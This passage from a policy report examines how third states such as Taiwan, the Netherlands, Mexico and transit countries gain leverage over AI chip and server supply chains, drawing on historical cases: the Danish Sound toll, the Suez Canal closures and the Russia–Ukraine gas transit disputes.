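# Third-state leverage over the supply of AI chips and computing hardware

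## What AI hardware passes through on its way to a data centre

American companies design most of the processors that train and run large AI systems. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of them, using machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. South Korean firms supply much of the memory, and factories in Taiwan, Mexico and Southeast Asia build the servers. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales to China of the most capable chips and the tools for making them. Export controls forbid sellers to send listed goods to certain destinations without the government's permission.

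Because the goods cross so many borders, the success of such controls depends partly on third states. A third state is a country that neither imposes a control nor is its target, but whose territory, waters or firms the goods depend on. Qatar, the Netherlands, Singapore and Mexico are examples. Some third states sit at a chokepoint, meaning a place or production step that goods must pass through and that is hard to replace or go around. A state has leverage when it can change another state's decision because the other state would lose something if cooperation stopped. A country can hold a chokepoint and still have very little leverage, and following one server from its raw inputs to the data centre helps show why.

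### From the gas field to the server hall

Chip fabrication plants, or fabs, use a great deal of electricity, and most of the advanced ones are in Taiwan, which has almost no fuel of its own. Taiwan imported over 94% of its energy in 2024, according to the *Taiwan Analysis Brief* (2026) from EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026) attributes nearly 48% of Taiwan's electricity in 2025 to liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled for transport by tanker, and 34% of that gas to Qatar. Qatari gas therefore generated about 16% of Taiwan's electricity. Tankers carrying it can reach the ocean only through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. Another third of the gas came from Australia, on routes that avoid the strait. All the gas comes ashore at three terminals, and EIA cites official estimates that Taiwan holds 10 to 11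 days of gas in stock, compared with 146 days of oil. A reserve like this, called a buffer stock, delays the harm from an interruption, in this case by less than two weeks.

Fabs also need helium, for cooling and for finding leaks. Simorre calculates from customs data that about 86% of Taiwan's helium came from Qatar in 2025. After war in the Gulf interrupted that supply in 2026, the United States provided nearly 60% of Taiwan's imports of helium and similar gases in the first half of the year, Taiwan News reported. A supplier's market share is therefore a poor guide to how long a buyer would need to find another supplier.

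Gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, is a harder case. China produces about 99% of the world's primary low-purity supply, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain is. Akimitsu also notes that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ%. Suppose, for illustration, that helium made up half a percent of a chip's cost. Doubling the helium price would then add half a percent to the cost of the chip, and the chipmaker would pay it. Without any helium, however, production would stop. A state that can only raise the price of such an input, for example through a toll, may collect useful revenue but will struggle to change anyone's policy that way. A state that can cut off the supply, for example by closing a route, has more leverage, at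 least until the buyer finds another source.

Chipmaking tools come next. Fabs print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Dutch government can therefore refuse a licence for any EUV machine leaving the country, but it does not control the supply of every part, and a foreign part can be a chokepoint too. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, lists some of what ASML buys in or makes abroad: a light source from San Diego, lasers from the German firm Trumpf, and mirrors that only Zeiss can supply.

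Once the fab has gas, power and tools, it can make the chip. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic manufacturing at 92%, but that figure comes from a 2021 source and doesn't include the advanced chips TSMC now makes in Arizona. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, fast memory placed beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make all of this memory. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC does roughly 90% of this work.

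American buyers still depend on Taiwan, despite a chip factory in Arizona, because of packaging. Many of the chips made there still go to Asia to be packaged, according to the market-research firm TrendForce, so a processor made near Phoenix for a data centre in Texas may cross the Pacific twice. In Business Phoenix's *TSMC-Amkor Deal Connects More of Arizona’s Chip Supply Chain* gives early 2028 as the expected start of advanced packaging at a plant that the American company Amkor is building nearby, and TSMC plans its own packaging plant in Arizona by 2029. Until then, the bypass (a route or supplier that avoids the chokepoint) for packaging is mostly planned rather than operating.

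Packaged processors go to companies that build them into servers and racks along with thousands of cheaper parts. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out that this stage is much harder to trace than the earlier ones, because it involves so many components and because assemblers spread it across Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. The United States imported $251 billion of computers and related equipment in 2025, over nine tenths of it from Mexico ($89.9 billion), Taiwan ($85.5 billion), Vietnam ($33.8 billion) and Thailand ($20.8 billion), according to Commerce Department data reported by Opportimes (2026). For servers alone, Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* reports shares of 36% for Taiwan and 34.5% for Mexico in the first half of 2026, with China down to 2%.

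Mexico exported $82.9 billion of servers in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026), but it also imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in the same months. Customs records count a machine's full value each time it crosses a border, so some of Mexico's apparent output is presumably Taiwanese hardware on its way north. Wherever these servers are made, they still cross Mexico's border. Southeast Asia has a similar and growing role. A July 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes Vietnam, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore as increasingly important assembly hubs for AI servers bound for North America and Europe. In November 2026, the US introduced a new rule on chips sent to the region.

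From the finished chip onwards, most of the value travels by air. Planes carried around three quarters of trade in AI-related goods by value in 2025, according to *Air Cargo, Trade, and Economic Growth in 2025*, a brief from IATA, the airlines' trade association. The share was over 99% for memory chips, 68% for data storage units and 56% for servers. The overall figure comes from 42 countries that account for 37% of world trade, so it only approximates the global share. IATA does not say how the other 44% of server trade moves. Some goes by ship, and some must go by truck between Mexico and the United States. Air freight makes sense for goods this valuable. AI-related products made up 53.5% of the value of air cargo in the sample but 7% of its weight, so they were worth about fifteen times as much per kilogram as other air cargo.

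Air freight also has bottlenecks. A complete AI rack is often too bulky and heavy for the hold of a passenger plane and has to go on a dedicated freighter. The president of EVA Air says that freighters from Asia to the United States are almost all full, according to People News' *航空業新紅利2》飛美貨機幾乎班班滿載 AI伺服器掀空運搶艙大戰*, a Taiwanese report of November 2026. EVA has nine freighters and its rival China Airlines has eighteen. Handling crews at Taoyuan, Taiwan's main airport, now deal with 80 to 90 extra freighter flights a month, and a typhoon in late October 2026 left cargo stranded on equipment that crews needed to load other planes (AviationPros, *AI Cargo Boom Exposes Ground Handling Capacity Constraints in Taiwan*).

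When a server reaches its destination country, it has to clear customs, where the importing state decides what may enter and what tariff applies. *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026) reports that the effective US tariff in 2025 was 4.5% on AI-relevant imports and 12.1% on other goods, because exemptions covered about 69% of the AI-relevant imports. The data centre then needs power, and the host country can set conditions on that too. Ireland's regulator, for example, requires new data centres to bring generation or storage capacity to match their demand, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). A country that wants to host computing power can therefore set terms even after the chips have arrived.

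### Passage, entry and production

The states along this route hold three kinds of control. Iran and Oman have some control over passage because they border a strait, and states with a canal or with airspace on a busy route have it too. Singapore, Malaysia and Mexico control entry and exit through their ports, airports, customs offices and permits. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan control a production step, as China does with gallium.

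Each kind of control affects the supply chain at a different point. A closed strait stops fuel and bulk gases rather than chips and most servers, which travel by air, and aircraft can usually fly around a country that shuts its airspace if they use extra fuel and time. Control over passage therefore affects AI hardware early and indirectly, through the fab's electricity and supplies. Control over entry and exit applies late, when the goods are finished and valuable and somebody might divert them, meaning deliver controlled goods to a user or country that the licence or rule did not allow. A hub with this kind of control is fairly easy to replace if goods only change planes there, but much harder to replace once it has assembly plants. Production steps are the hardest to bypass, but a company usually controls them, and the government has to secure the cooperation of that company, which has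 customers to lose.

International law gives these states very unequal rights to refuse passage. Ships and aircraft of every nation have a right of transit passage through straits used for international navigation, including Hormuz and Malacca. They may pass through continuously and without delay, and the bordering states may not suspend the right. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea codifies this rule. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the convention. The United States accepts the rule as customary law, but Iran holds that only parties to the convention may claim the right, and this disagreement matters in the dispute over Iranian tolls. Older treaties govern the Danish and Turkish straits. Canals run through national territory, so Egypt and Panama may charge tolls, though treaties oblige both to keep their canals open to ships of all nations. Ports lie in internal waters,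 where a state may refuse entry to almost any foreign ship not in distress, and may inspect and detain cargo. The 1944 Chicago Convention gives each state full sovereignty over the airspace above its land and territorial sea, so a scheduled cargo flight needs permission to cross, which many states have granted one another in advance by treaty. Article V of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), on freedom of transit, requires members of the World Trade Organization to let goods bound for other countries pass by the most convenient routes, free of customs duties. Article XXI lets a member set that obligation aside for its essential security interests in wartime or another emergency in international relations, and in 2019 a WTO panel accepted Russia's use of the exception to restrict transit from Ukraine. Governments invoke the same exception when they refuse to export a chip or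 a lithography machine.

A strait state therefore has the weakest legal right to refuse, and a state that hosts a production step has close to the strongest. In practice, a strait state with missiles can scare off shippers and their insurers regardless of the convention, and a state with the full legal right to withhold a machine may be afraid to do so.

### How export controls follow goods abroad

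American export controls still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States, which makes them harder to evade. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues export licences, which give an exporter permission to send a listed item to a given destination or buyer. For AI chips, it sets the licensing thresholds largely by total processing performance (TPP), a regulatory measure of a chip's computing power. Sending imported goods on to another country is called re-export. A distributor in Kuala Lumpur needs a BIS licence to re-export an American chip to a restricted destination, just as a seller in California would need one to export it there.

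Two further rules extend US export controls to goods that have never been in the United States. The de minimis rule covers a foreign product if American components exceed a certain share of its value, normally 25%. BIS can lower that share for particular goods. Dylan recounts that in October 2023 it set the share at zero for some Dutch lithography machines bound for advanced chip production, so a single American part was enough to bring a machine under US controls. The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts. Chip designers everywhere depend on American design software and fabs depend on American tools, so this rule can apply to practically any advanced chip in the world.

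On paper this leaves third states with very little say, but the United States needs help enforcing its rules abroad, and third states with busy ports and airports are the ones able to provide it. BIS relies on end-use checks, which are inspections abroad to confirm that controlled goods are where the buyer said they would be and serve the declared purpose. American officials have no authority of their own to enter a building in another country, so they need at least the tolerance of its government. They also depend on that government for access to customs declarations and company registers, and for the power to seize shipments. Washington can fine a company that does business in the United States or cut it off from American suppliers, which is a serious threat to a large distributor but much less of one to a newly created shell company.

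Transit is the passage of goods through a country on the way to a further destination, and transshipment is their transfer from one carrier to another in that country. Both matter because they place the goods under a third state's jurisdiction. This may last only hours, but during that time only that state's officials have the authority to open the crate.

### When control over a route becomes leverage

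The best-known account of how governments exploit such positions is "weaponised interdependence", a term that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced in 2019. In Akimitsu's summary, a state with jurisdiction over the central nodes of a global network can deny an adversary access, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or gather information from what flows through the nodes, which they call the panopticon effect. Their account builds on Albert Hirschman's 1945 argument that unequal trade dependence gives political power to the partner that needs the trade less, because that partner can threaten to end it.

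Discussion of weaponised interdependence tends to centre on great powers, above all the United States. For a smaller country on the route, the panopticon effect may well be more useful than the power to deny passage. A customs service that never stops a shipment still knows who sent it, who received it and what the papers declared, and it can share that information with Washington quickly or slowly without closing the route. Denial is riskier, because each use gives the other side a reason to build a bypass. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, accordingly advises governments that control a chokepoint to work with allies to hold it in reserve as a deterrent, rather than use it routinely.

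Dylan studied how much bargaining power a chokepoint gives a government that tries to use it. He interviewed former senior officials from both sides of the 2022 to 2024 talks between the United States and the Netherlands over ASML's sales to China, the case in which one would most expect a smaller country to succeed. Dylan found that control of ASML gave the Dutch little leverage by itself, and drew from this three conditions that a middle power must meet together to gain leverage from a chokepoint.

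A third state has leverage only if the leading power cannot easily replace what it supplies. EUV machines meet this condition, but the evidence from 2026 suggests that Qatari helium meets it only for a while. Leverage can also shrink as alternatives are built. TSMC's near-monopoly on advanced packaging gives Taiwan more leverage now than it will once the Arizona plants open.

Losing access must also hurt the leading power more than it hurts the holder. This depends on each side's outside option, which is what it can still get without an agreement. Mexico's position looks strong but fails on this point. It supplies about a third of American server imports, and an interruption would delay many data centres. But 93.9% of its server exports went to the United States in the year to June 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, and servers were on course to overtake cars and car parts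 among the country's exports. American buyers could get some of their servers from Taiwan, Vietnam and Thailand instead, while Mexican factories have no other customer nearly as large as the United States.

Finally, the holder has to be able to withstand escalation, at least for as long as the dispute matters. Escalation may be vertical, within the same industry, as when the leading power withholds components that the holder's factories need. It may also be horizontal, spreading to finance, tariffs or military protection. Small allies of the United States will find this condition the hardest to meet, because they depend so heavily on the country they would be pressing.

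These conditions are a sensible way to assess the cases that follow, though they come from a single negotiation in which leverage mostly failed to appear. That negotiation is good evidence of what the Dutch lacked, but weaker evidence that a state meeting all three conditions would get its way, or that a state missing one would get nothing. Dylan is also writing about power that rests on threatening to withhold something the leading power already has. A transit state's leverage often comes instead from help the other government does not yet have, such as inspections, records or seizures. Refusing that help is much less provocative than closing a strait, and what the state can get in return for providing it depends mainly on what the other government would have to spend to get the same result alone.

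## Tolls and closures at sea: the Danish Sound and the Suez Canal

From the 1420s until 1857, Denmark charged foreign merchant ships a toll to sail into or out of the Baltic through the Sound, the narrow strait between present-day Denmark and Sweden. The ships carried grain, timber, hemp and copper from ports such as Danzig, Riga and St Petersburg to western Europe, whose navies needed much of it to build and rig their ships. Denmark neither produced nor bought most of this cargo, but its control of the strait let it draw part of its income from the trade. Egypt has also earned billions from the Suez Canal, which other countries' trade depends on, but war closed the canal in 1956 and again in 1967, and attacks on shipping have kept many vessels away since 2023.

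### How the Sound toll worked

King Erik of Pomerania introduced the toll when his kingdom held both shores of the Sound. He built a castle at Helsingør (Elsinore), at the narrowest point, and usually charged each ship one noble, an English coin containing 7.8 grams of gold, according to Gøbel (2010), *Øresundstolden og dens regnskaber 1497-1857*. Denmark also collected tolls in the two other channels past the Danish islands, the Great Belt and the Little Belt. Only the Sound suited large ships, according to the University of Oxford's *Having Fun with a Unique Source*, so ships could not avoid the toll by taking another sea route.

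A flat fee per ship did not rise with the value of the cargo. In 1567, with the Netherlands in revolt against Spain, the Danish king's chief minister added a charge on the cargo. The king's income from the Sound rose from 45,000 rigsdaler (the Danish silver currency) in 1566 to 132,500 in 1567, according to Hvidegaard's *Øresundstolden på Christian 4.’s tid* (2000). Spain pressured Denmark into dropping the charge in 1568, but Denmark restored it in 1571, when Spain's hold on the Netherlands was weak.

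Captains had to anchor at Helsingør and take their papers ashore, where officials worked out the toll item by item. Gøbel reproduces the entry for a Dutch skipper who passed on 9 October 1689, bound from Danzig for Amsterdam. He owed nearly 109 daler in all, made up of one daler for each of 82 lasts of wheat (a last was a bulk measure of cargo), half a daler for each last of barley, a quarter for buckwheat and potash, and four daler towards the lighthouses. To discourage captains from undervaluing their goods, the Crown reserved the right to buy a cargo at its declared price. Cheating was still common. Hvidegaard cites an estimate that the true traffic in spices, silk and cloth was often several times the amount recorded in the registers, and mentions captains who declared copper as iron or wheat as rye.

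Between 1567 and 1587 the toll brought in about 100,000 rigsdaler a year, roughly 45% of a total state income of 220,000 to 230,000. Gøbel puts the share at only about 4.5% in the late 1600s, after Denmark had cut its rates and, presumably, raised far more from other taxes. The share then rose to around 8% in the 1780s and 10% for much of the nineteenth century. These percentages understate the toll's value to the kings, because until 1771 the money went into their own purse rather than the general treasury.

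### Why other countries paid

For most of this time the toll was low. The cargo charge was usually a couple of per cent of a good's value, and the rates on salt, herring, wheat, rye and bar iron were the same in 1643 as in 1572, Hvidegaard found. Merchants were used to paying tolls on rivers, and in return for this one they got lights, buoys and some protection from pirates. Denmark also had the guns and warships to enforce payment.

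Rivalry among those who paid the toll mattered at least as much. The German trading city of Lübeck cared less about the toll than about the chance that the Danish king would close the Sound to its Dutch competitors. The Dutch were willing to pay as long as the king kept the Sound open to them. Both had something to gain from good relations with Denmark, so they never united against it.

Christian IV tested this tolerance. In 1638 he raised the charge on ships by a third and, by Gøbel's account, quadrupled the charge on many goods. The toll on saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder, was 80%. Annual toll income rose from 233,000 rigsdaler in 1635 to 499,000 in 1641. The Dutch protested, Sweden invaded in 1643, and Denmark lost the war. Under the treaties of 1645 Denmark cut its rates sharply, exempted more Swedish trade, and gave up the right to search Dutch ships. Toll income averaged 125,000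 rigsdaler a year over the next five years, a quarter of the 1641 figure.

The toll alone does not explain this defeat or the loss of provinces to Sweden, though Danish historians have often blamed it for both. Hvidegaard shows that Christian had returned most rates to their normal level by November 1641, two years before the invasion, and Sweden had other reasons to fight. But the high rates had annoyed the Dutch, whose ships made up more than half the traffic, just when Denmark needed support. Denmark also lost the eastern shore of the Sound in 1658, but kept collecting the toll for another two centuries.

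### The American refusal

By the 1840s traffic was more than ten times its early sixteenth-century level, with a record 21,538 passages in 1847. Shipowners now complained more about the stop at Helsingør than about the money. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, a committee of the British House of Commons heard in 1856 that British trade paid about £70,000 a year in dues, but that the total cost was £200,000 to £300,000 once agents' fees and lost time were included. The anchorage was exposed, and ships sometimes collided or ran ashore while their masters dealt with the paperwork. One member put the average delay at three days, and another replied that the same man had told the committee it was 24 hours.

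The United States, which had very little trade in the Baltic, made the challenge that ended the toll. In the *General Convention of Friendship, Commerce, and Navigation* of 1826, Denmark had promised that American ships would pay no more in the Sound than those of the most favoured nation. President Franklin Pierce, in his *Second Annual Message* of December 1854, told Congress that the toll rested only on such treaties and had no basis in the general law of nations. He conceded that the 1826 treaty might imply an agreement to pay while it lasted, so he recommended giving the one year's notice needed to end it. The treaty lapsed on 15 April 1856.

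Denmark answered that its right was older than the treaties, which had only regulated the rates. It also had a practical reason to refuse the Americans an exemption, since many of its other treaties contained most-favoured-nation clauses and exempting one country would have meant exempting nearly all of them. These clauses had helped make the toll acceptable, because no country had to fear that a competitor was paying less. Now they meant that a country with perhaps one two-hundredth of the traffic could bring down the whole system. Denmark could have used force against American ships, but that would have been reckless for so little revenue.

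When Denmark invited the trading nations to a conference on buying out the toll, the United States did not attend. It was willing to help pay for lights and buoys but not for passage. It argued that if Denmark could charge ships at the Sound, other states could do the same at Gibraltar or the Dardanelles.

### What the buyout cost

The conference opened in Copenhagen in January 1856. The Danish delegates calculated that the toll on goods and the lighthouse dues together yielded about 2.25 million rigsdaler a year. They multiplied this by 25, the price of a permanent income if investors expect a 4% return, and arrived at 56.2 million. They then offered to accept 35 million, or 15.6 years' income, which implies a return of 6.4%. The gap between the two sums gives a rough idea of how insecure the income had become, although Denmark may have started high to leave room for bargaining.

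Britain hesitated at first, as it was still at war with Russia. According to Hansard, the Chancellor of the Exchequer explained in June 1857 that Britain could not copy the Americans because its own treaties with Denmark had recognised the toll since 1670. Once Russia and other countries had accepted the offer, however, British ships risked being the only ones still paying. Britain's share was £1,125,206, about 16 years of its dues at £70,000 a year. Counting the full burden of £200,000 to £300,000 a year, Britain would recover the payment in four to six years.

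The Copenhagen Convention, signed on 14 March 1857, abolished the toll from 1 April. The Chancellor put the total owed at 30,476,325 rigsdaler, including 10.1 million from Britain, 9.7 million from Russia, 4.4 million from Prussia and 1.2 million from France. Gøbel gives 33.5 million, which presumably includes states outside the main treaty. Brazil never settled its bill, and the Danish prime minister waived it in 2007. The United States agreed to pay about $393,000 under a separate convention, and President James Buchanan asked for the money in his *Message to Congress Transmitting a Convention with Denmark* of January 1858.

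Britain had also insisted that Denmark cut the duty it had charged since 1838 on goods crossing its territory by land. British merchants believed the duty was meant to stop traders from avoiding the Sound by rail. The Danish government denied this, and the demand so offended some ministers that the finance minister offered to resign. Denmark finally cut the duty by four fifths. If the merchants were right, Denmark had been protecting its chokepoint by taxing the alternative route, which works only for a state that controls both routes.

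### Suez in 1956 and 1967

The Suez Canal saves ships between Europe and Asia the voyage round southern Africa. In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran it, whose main owners were the British government and French investors. Traffic continued until that autumn, when Israel, Britain and France invaded and Egypt sank ships in the channel. The canal stayed shut until the spring of 1957. American financial pressure forced Britain to withdraw. Egypt kept the canal and the tolls, and later compensated the shareholders.

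The next closure was much longer, lasting exactly eight years. Egypt shut the canal on 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War, and trapped fifteen cargo ships inside. When the fighting ended, Israeli troops held the east bank and Egyptian troops the west, so the canal became the front line. Egypt could bear the loss of the tolls partly because Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya agreed in August 1967 to pay it a yearly subsidy.

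Shippers went round the Cape of Good Hope. For a tanker sailing from the Persian Gulf to Rotterdam, this lengthened the voyage from about 6,500 nautical miles to 11,000. Bigger ships cover the extra distance at a lower cost per tonne. A hull with twice the length, width and depth holds eight times as much oil but needs only about four times as much plating and barely any more crew. Before 1967 the canal could take loaded tankers of roughly 60,000 tons. Shipowners had already begun to build much larger ships, partly because of the 1956 scare, and a Japanese tanker of over 200,000 tons entered service in 1966. The long closure made such ships the obvious choice, and within two years tankers of more than 300,000 tons were carrying Gulf oil round the Cape.

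These ships were still in service when the canal reopened in 1975, and they were too deep to pass through it fully loaded. Egypt had to invest heavily to win back the business it had lost. It spent the following years dredging the channel for bigger ships, and with Arab partners it built an oil pipeline from the Red Sea to the Mediterranean.

### How much trade the closure cost

Economists have trouble measuring how distance affects trade, because countries far apart also tend to differ in language, tastes and history. The 1967 closure of the Suez Canal lengthened some sea routes overnight and left others unchanged, for reasons that had nothing to do with most of the countries involved. *Distance, Trade, and Income* (Feyrer, 2009) uses the closure as a natural experiment, an unplanned event that works roughly like a controlled trial.

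Feyrer divided the globe into squares of one degree and calculated the quickest voyage between each pair of countries, with and without the canal, for a ship steaming at 20 knots and allowing for ocean currents. The study then followed trade between 2,605 pairs of countries from 1958 to 1984, using the equation

ln(trade) = α + pair effect + year effect + β × ln(sea distance) + error

The pair effect controls for everything permanent about two countries, such as a shared language, and the year effect controls for worldwide booms and slumps. The estimate of β therefore comes from the changes in distance when the canal closed and reopened. This coefficient is an elasticity, the approximate percentage change in trade for each 1% increase in distance.

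After an adjustment of about three years, β settled at around −0.5, which means that doubling the sea route between two countries would eventually reduce their trade by about 29% (2^−0.5 ≈ 0.71). Estimates that average over the whole period, including the years of adjustment, are closer to zero, with some at −0.15. Conventional studies, which compare near and distant countries at one point in time, find an average closer to −0.9. Feyrer concludes that transport costs account for less than half of the usual distance effect.

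The closure hurt some countries far more than others. The average sea distance to a country's partners, weighted by trade, rose by about 31% for Pakistan and India and 24% for Kenya, but by only 3.3% for Britain and 0.8% for the United States. Feyrer also estimates that a 1% fall in trade lowered income per person by about a quarter of a per cent. On these figures, India lost roughly 13% of its trade and 3% of its income per person. A closure gives a state leverage only if it hurts someone who can grant what the state wants. Neither India nor Kenya could move the armies off the canal banks, and the United States, which had influence over Israel, saw little effect on its trade.

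Trade also seems to have responded less to the reopening than to the closure. Feyrer suggests that shippers had settled into other arrangements, that they knew of the reopening a year ahead, and that more goods were travelling by air. The smaller response fits the idea that traders keep using a bypass after the closure ends, but the evidence is weak, because the difference is statistically significant only when the adjustment years are included. The study also leaves out oil exporters, and oil was the canal's main cargo, so it can't show how much the supertankers reduced the effect of the closure.

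### What Egypt has lost since 2023

In November 2023 the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of north-western Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea. The canal stayed open, but ships using it to reach Asia have to sail past Yemen, so many companies returned to the Cape route. Egypt's canal revenue fell from about $10.25 billion in 2023 to about $4 billion in 2024.

The recovery has been slow. Revenue rose 23% to $4.67 billion in fiscal year 2025/26 (Hartley, 2026, *Suez Canal Revenue Rises 23 Percent in the 2025/2026 Fiscal Year*). In October 2026 income was still under half its peak, and Egypt's prime minister put the loss at more than $6 billion a year (Ncube, 2026, *Suez Canal Revenue Still Far Below Peak, Egypt Says*). The monthly figures look better. CairoScene's *Suez Canal Revenues Rise 57% Year-on-Year in August 2026* (2026) gives $567.1 million for August, against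 $326 million a year earlier. Those amounts imply a rise of 74%, not the 57% in the title, and a full year at the August rate would bring in about $6.8 billion.

Egypt has adjusted its canal prices as the danger to ships has changed. At the start of 2026 it was offering large container ships a 15% discount to win them back, according to Money.bg's Bulgarian report *Суецкият канал повиши приходите си, но още не наваксва спада от 2024-а*. By June, with traffic recovering, it had raised its surcharges and imposed its first on container ships, according to The Middle East Observer's *Suez Canal Targets $10bn Revenue as Traffic Rebounds 23.6%* (2026). A shipowner will pay no more for the canal than it saves compared with the Cape route, after allowing for insurance and the risk of attack. The Houthis owned no part of the canal, but they reduced that saving by making ships afraid to use the route.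 Egypt could do little about this and lost revenue despite its legal right to charge tolls.

### When a toll becomes too much

The two waterways suggest that a moderate toll can last for centuries, while a closure gives everyone a reason to look for another route. Traders have little reason to build a new kind of ship to avoid a toll of 2% of a cargo's value. If they can't get through at all, they have a strong reason to build one, and they may go on using it after the route reopens.

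The effect of a closure also depends on how long it lasts and what other routes exist. Frederik II of Denmark closed the Sound three times during his war with Sweden between 1563 and 1570, and the toll was stronger afterward than before. His closures were short, and large ships had no other way out of the Baltic. When Suez closed, ships already had another route, though it was slow and expensive. The canal stayed closed for eight years, which was long enough to build a fleet for that route.

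The end of the Danish toll is harder to fit into this pattern. Denmark had not closed the Sound, its charges in the 1850s were generally lower than before, and no new sea route had taken the traffic away. The toll failed politically, because one country, the United States, refused to pay and the treaties spread the consequences to all the others. It had also become a heavier burden than its rates suggest. If British merchants lost three or four pounds for every pound that Denmark received, they had good reason to welcome the American challenge. A state that inspects goods in transit today faces the same problem when its checks cost shippers more in delay than in fees.

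No country has since made a lasting practice of charging tolls as Denmark did. *The illogicality of charging tolls for passage through the Strait of Hormuz*, published in April 2026 by Derasat, a Bahraini think tank opposed to Iran's new transit fees, finds no established practice of compulsory tolls in any major natural strait since 1945. Yet Denmark did well by giving up its toll, collecting more than a decade's income for a right that its largest customers had begun to doubt. It got that price because it sold while most of them still accepted that they owed the toll.

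## Russian gas through Ukraine, and how a transit state's share can be calculated

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine took over the pipelines that carried Siberian gas to Europe, and Russia had no other route. The two countries spent much of the next 33 years arguing over what Ukraine should get for letting the gas through. Ships could sail round Africa when the Suez Canal closed, but piped gas can go only where a pipeline has been built. There are few possible routes, and engineers know roughly what each would cost, so economists have been able to estimate how an exporter and the transit countries might divide the profit.

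### Gas in exchange for transit

Ukraine and Russia depended equally on each other, Ukraine for gas and Russia for pipelines. In the 2000s Ukraine produced about 20 billion cubic metres (bcm) of gas a year and imported around another 50 bcm, according to *The Russo-Ukrainian gas dispute of January 2009* (Pirani, Stern and Yafimava, 2009). During the 1990s Russia sold Ukraine gas at prices that probably didn't cover the cost of delivery. Ukraine still fell behind on its bills, and gas disappeared from the transit pipes. Russia cut off supplies several times and pressed for a share in the pipelines as payment. Most of this trade was barter, and some agreements offset the cost of stationing Russia's Black Sea Fleet in Crimea against the gas, according to *Russian Gas, Ukrainian Pipelines, and European Supply Security* (2009), published by the Berlin research institute SWP. These arrangements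 made it hard to say what transit actually cost.

The flow of Russian gas through Ukraine peaked at 141 billion cubic metres in 1998, according to the Kennan Institute. By then Russia was opening its first pipeline to bypass Ukraine, Yamal–Europe, which runs through Belarus and Poland. In 2003 it added Blue Stream, which runs under the Black Sea to Turkey. *The Russian-Ukrainian gas crisis of January 2006* (Stern, 2006) reports that more than 80% of Russian gas exports to Europe still crossed Ukraine in 2004.

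### The interruptions of 2006 and 2009

European gas prices followed the price of oil, which rose steeply after 2002. In 2004 Ukraine paid $50 for 1,000 cubic metres of gas that would have fetched about $143 at the European border. Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas exporter, wanted Ukraine to pay the European price minus the cost of transport. When talks failed, Gazprom stopped deliveries meant for Ukraine on 1 January 2006 but kept pumping gas for Europe. Ukraine took what it needed from that flow, although its officials denied doing so.

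The Independent reported in *Russian-Ukraine gas dispute hits EU countries with major cuts in deliveries* that gas reaching Hungary, Poland and Austria fell by between 14% and 40%. According to the European Commission's *The January 2009 Gas Supply Disruption to the EU* (2009), supplies to the EU recovered after one day, and storage easily covered the missing 80 million cubic metres. Shortfalls lasted longer in the very cold weeks that followed. Stern (2006) notes that buyers in Poland, Hungary, Italy and Austria received 10% to 35% less than they had requested on many days in February and March.

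After the January dispute, Ukraine paid $95, less than half what Gazprom's formula would have required. Its transit fee rose from $1.09 to $1.60 for moving 1,000 cubic metres of gas 100 kilometres. Gazprom ended the barter and became the only buyer of Turkmen gas, which Ukraine had previously bought directly. Pirani and colleagues explain that Gazprom could not impose European prices because Ukraine had shown it would use its near-monopoly of the route.

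In 2008 the discount on imported gas was worth more to Ukraine than its transit fees. Ukraine paid about $148 less per 1,000 cubic metres than the estimated European equivalent price. On imports of 54.5 billion cubic metres, it saved about $8 billion, while transit fees brought in $2.2 billion. Ukraine's control of the pipes explains only part of the discount, because oil prices were exceptionally high that year and Ukraine could hardly have afforded the full European price.

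The next dispute was much worse. During 2008 the two sides came within $40 of each other on price, but the financial crisis hit both economies, and they also disagreed about Ukraine's debts. Gazprom again cut off Ukraine's own supply on 1 January 2009. Ukraine then used some of the transit gas to power the compressors that push gas along the pipes. Gazprom called this theft and put the amount at 65.3 million cubic metres over four days, less than a quarter of one day's normal flow to Europe. On 5 January Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, agreed on television to reduce deliveries. By 7 January no gas was flowing, and each side accused the other of shutting the system.

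Europe received no Russian gas through Ukraine for 13 days in the middle of winter. Sixteen EU members and Moldova lost supplies, and the EU lost 20% of its gas overall. Bulgaria, Serbia, Macedonia and Moldova lost all their Russian gas and Slovakia lost 97%, while the cuts were 15% in France and 10% in Germany. Moldova had no gas storage and no alternative fuel. Ukraine was better prepared, and ran its transit pipes backwards to bring gas from stores in the west to cities in the east. Pirani and colleagues doubt that its engineers could have improvised this. EU monitors arrived on 11 January, but they could not restart the flow until Russia and Ukraine agreed.

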